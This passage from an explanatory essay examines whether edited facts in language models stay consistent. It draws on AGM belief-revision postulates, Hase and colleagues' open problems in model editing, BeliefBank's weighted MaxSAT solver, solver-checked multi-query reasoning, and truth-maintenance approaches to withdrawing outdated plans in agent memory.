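Two other properties that people might expect do not hold. First, storing an edit outside the model does not remove the old fact from the weights. The old fact can come back whenever the retriever misses the edit, the model rejects it, or the user challenges it. Second, MeLLo does not check whether separate answers agree. Its program starts each question with a fresh prompt and keeps no record of earlier answers. MQuAKE does not check this either, because its multi-hop accuracy metric never compares one answer with another, although Zhong and colleagues present it as a measure of whether models use edited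 knowledge consistently.

### What the theory of belief revision requires

Long before language models, philosophers and computer scientists worked on a more general version of this problem in belief revision, the study of how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes AGM as the dominant theory. AGM is named for the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

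AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that already contains everything that follows from it. $K + p$ is the result of simply adding the sentence $p$ and all the new consequences. $K \ast p$ is the result of revising by $p$, which may mean giving up some old beliefs to make room. The theory doesn't specify how to revise. It sets out conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should satisfy. These are the six basic ones, each with an example of how a system with an edited-fact memory could violate it:

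| Postulate | Condition | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \ast p$ contains everything that follows from it | The system names Carminowe as Prince's sibling, but not Prince as Carminowe's |
| Success | $K \ast p$ contains $p$ | It retrieves the Burnham edit and answers "Starmer" |
| Inclusion | $K \ast p$ contains nothing that isn't in $K + p$ | After adding Carminowe as a sibling, it also names him as Prince's father |
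| Vacuity | If $p$ doesn't contradict $K$, then $K \ast p$ contains all of $K + p$ | After adding Carminowe, it no longer names Prince's sister Tyka |
| Consistency | $K \ast p$ contains no contradiction, unless $p$ is itself contradictory | It names both Paris and Los Angeles as the next Olympic host |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, $K \ast p = K \ast q$ | It applies an edit stored in one wording but not in an equivalent one |

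No practical system could satisfy all of these. A logically closed set is infinite, since every belief has endless trivial consequences. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls such sets idealized and distinguishes them from belief bases, which list some sentences without adding everything that follows. An edited-fact memory is much more like a belief base. In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) points out that real agents often break the postulates, and that those revisions are irrational under the theory.

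Some theorists also drop Success. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) covers revisions that always produce a consistent set but don't always accept the new sentence. A model behaves this way if it rejects an edit as implausible. That may be sensible for a claim on a web page, but an operator who has already checked an edit wants the model to accept it.

The postulates rule out some bad revisions, but they also leave open which other beliefs should survive an edit. When an edit contradicts an old belief, as most do, Vacuity doesn't apply, and Inclusion is automatically true because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so $K + p$ contains every sentence. An agent could therefore respond to the Burnham edit by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its logical consequences, and still satisfy all six postulates.

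### Why one edit doesn't settle what else should change

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing inherits this difficulty. They list twelve open problems, several of which concern what the right answer after an edit would be. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many places he might live. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but there is no generally accepted way to measure that similarity.

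An edit in the form (s, r, o → o\*) avoids part of the problem because it names the new object, but it leaves other facts open. When James Watt becomes the creator of *WALL-E*, he is still at the University of Glasgow in MQuAKE's answer key. Someone could just as reasonably infer that the creator of a Pixar film worked for Pixar, and answer "Emeryville" instead of "Beijing". Because the benchmark needs one official answer, it adopts a convention that the edit alone doesn't imply, which is that every unedited fact in its database stays as it was.

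Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. This should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The size of the change depends on what else someone believes and how strong the evidence is, and an ordinary edit doesn't include that information.

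To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took facts from Wikidata and added dependencies, for instance that a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens and trained a small transformer on it from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit:

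$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{u} p(\text{occupation} \mid u)\; p(u)$$

Here $u$ stands for each place where the person may have studied. Suppose an edit raises the probability that someone attended a certain university to 0.95. If 60% of that university's graduates in the corpus are politicians, this alone gives "politician" a probability of 0.57, whatever the person's occupation seemed to be before the edit.

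The transformer learned every edited fact through fine-tuning. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit should have changed a woman's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. It also failed at simple logic. After learning that she attended a different university, it still didn't assign a high probability to the statement that this was true.

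This is a harsh test for a model with only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues expect that larger models might do better. It also edits the model's weights rather than putting facts in the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares language models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner when the evidence is in the prompt. The models' probabilities diverged substantially from the ideal after only a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning reduced the gap, and modern reasoning models came very close to the ideal in at least one test. So a strong model may be able to infer an edit's probable consequences if the prompt contains the edit and the relevant background evidence. But a memory can't guarantee the right conclusion when the edit and the known facts don't determine one.

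### Checking answers against one another

Agreement between different answers is easier to define. If a system stores its answers and has a list of rules, a program can search for contradictions. BeliefBank, which predates MeLLo by two years, does this with a model's own answers instead of edits.

Each entry is a sentence with a truth value and a weight for the model's confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The rules have weights too. One example is that if X is a dog, X has a tail, with a penalty of 0.8 for breaking the rule. A constraint solver then chooses a truth value for every sentence so that the total penalty is as low as possible:

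$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{\text{flipped answers}} w_i \; + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} v_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the model's confidence in an answer, $v_j$ is the weight of a rule, and $\lambda$ sets how easily the rules can override the model's answers. This kind of problem is called weighted MaxSAT.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose, with invented weights and $\lambda = 1$, that its confidence is 0.9 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.6 for "vertebrate", and that breaking a rule carries a penalty of 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, for a penalty of 1. Flipping "plant" carries a penalty of 0.9, plus 1 for breaking the rule that trees are plants. Flipping "vertebrate" carries a penalty of only 0.6, so the solver flips that answer.

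BeliefBank also has a feedback mechanism. When a new question arrives, it adds up to three related beliefs to the prompt, such as "a swallow is not a fish" before a question about whether swallows have gills.

The researchers tested the system on 12,525 true-or-false statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the stored answers obey. F1 measures accuracy by balancing false positives against missed true statements.

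| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Using both brought F1 to 86.6. However, the gain in accuracy comes partly from how the test was made. The researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the rest with the same rules that the solver enforces, so obeying the rules brings a system's answers closer to the answer key.

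The solver can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one to make the answers consistent. For example, the model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules link these traits to being a cat. Together, the rules outweighed the correct answer, and the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

The remaining limits mostly concern scale. People selected the rules by hand from an existing database, all the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the domain was tiny. The solver may also change an answer after the user has acted on it.

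One small experiment comes close to knowledge editing. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than with the solver alone, beyond the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves. An operator could also set an unlimited penalty for violating any edit or rule. The solver would then either find a set of answers that fits all the edits and rules or report that none exists. This would guarantee consistency, but only for the stored answers and the listed rules.

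#### Later systems

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) replaces hand-written rules with rules the model generates. For each question, the model produces the relevant beliefs and the connections between them, and a solver then reduces the contradictions. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 points without any loss of accuracy. But because the rules come from the same fallible model as the answers, the solver can enforce a false rule.

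Another option is to train the model on the rules. On BeliefBank's data, the method in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) beat a system that used an external solver. The trained model doesn't need a solver when it answers questions, but training only makes contradictions less likely.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, return to a solver and check each answer as the model gives it. Their benchmark has 390 case files, such as schedules or access rules, with several related questions about each. The model has to decide whether the case file proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it unknown. The system then works as follows:

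1. The model translates its answer into a logical formula. "Unknown" adds no formula.
2. A solver tests whether the case file and all the answers so far can be true together.
3. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of statements that conflict.
4. The model revises its latest answer or, if necessary, an earlier one. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

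| Method | Correct answers (%) | Sets of answers without a contradiction (%) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 80 | 56 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 86 | 63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check and repair | 85 | 94 | 1.55 |

The share of "unknown" answers changed by less than one percentage point, so the system did not avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" much more often. The weak step is again the translation into logic, which was right in 91% to 95% of the cases that people checked. The paper's numbers need some caution, because the counts for that check don't add up and another table gives a much lower baseline accuracy for the same model.

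The method could work with an edited-fact memory if the edits replaced the case file. It would detect that Burnham and Starmer can't both be prime minister, as long as someone had supplied the rule that only one person can hold the office at a time.

### Withdrawing plans that rested on an old fact

Comparing answers doesn't help with the Friday meeting, because the assistant never answers a question about the user's availability. The assistant needs a record that the plan depended on a fact that has changed. Programs called truth maintenance systems have kept such records since Jon Doyle described one in 1979. They store the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when those reasons no longer hold. *MemShift* (2026) points out that BeliefBank's rules connect beliefs with one another but don't connect a derived value with the version of the source that produced it.

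Several systems from 2026 bring the idea to language-model agents. The main difficulty is that people rarely state their reasons, so a model has to infer them. StateGraph, by Wang and colleagues, proposes pairs of entries that may depend on each other. For each pair, the model judges whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If not, StateGraph records a strict dependency. When a fact changes, the program withdraws an entry only if a strict dependency fails and nothing else supports the entry. If the failed dependency is weak, the program marks the unsupported entry as uncertain.

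On the researchers' 50 test cases, StateGraph failed to withdraw 10.8% of the entries it should have withdrawn, compared with 29.6% for the best earlier memory system in the comparison. But StateGraph's first step proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies. The same model proposes the dependencies, checks them and looks for other support, so it can repeat one mistake at every stage. The paper leaves out its results on actions because the records were incomplete, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would have cancelled the meeting.

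Related systems have the same weakness. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), the model that extracts the reasons sees only part of the memory. *TRACE* (2026) identifies entries that may be outdated and then verifies them, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee finding every implicit dependency. *PACMI* (2026) keeps outdated entries because they are still needed to answer questions about the past.

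These methods also cover only what is in the memory. If a model writes "Dear Sir Keir" from its weights, no stored plan depends on the old fact, so the program has nothing to withdraw.

### Is high accuracy enough?

Guaranteed consistency arguably matters little if nearly all the answers are right. True answers can't contradict each other, so a perfectly accurate system would be consistent without any solver. Checking also takes time. Hase and colleagues list this among their open problems, because an agent that spent all its time making its beliefs coherent would never get anything done. People don't work out every consequence of what they learn either. If a system is right 99% of the time, a guarantee would add little for a user who wants to know who the prime minister is.

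The reply is weaker when someone relies on many answers together. With 99% accuracy and independent errors, a report that uses 20 answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. The DeepSeek-R1 results also show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. Majority voting gave slightly more correct answers than the solver, but more than a third of its sets still contained a contradiction. Voting treats each question separately, so it can't detect when two answers contradict each other.

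An average also doesn't show which questions fail. If the retriever misses an edit for a particular wording, it will miss that edit every time the wording is used, because the same words produce the same vector. An accuracy of 99% may therefore mean that one wording in a hundred fails however often a user repeats it.

A consistent system can still be wrong. A system that always treats Starmer as prime minister never contradicts itself, even if he has left office, and BeliefBank's solver labeled a rat as a cat to keep its beliefs consistent. If mistakes do little harm and people ask isolated questions, I'd put the effort into accuracy. If an agent acts on the answers or a document combines many of them, it is worth adding a solver or a graph query as well. An operator can test for both accuracy and consistency by giving the system groups of related questions about each edit, in several wordings,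 and counting only the groups in which every answer is right.
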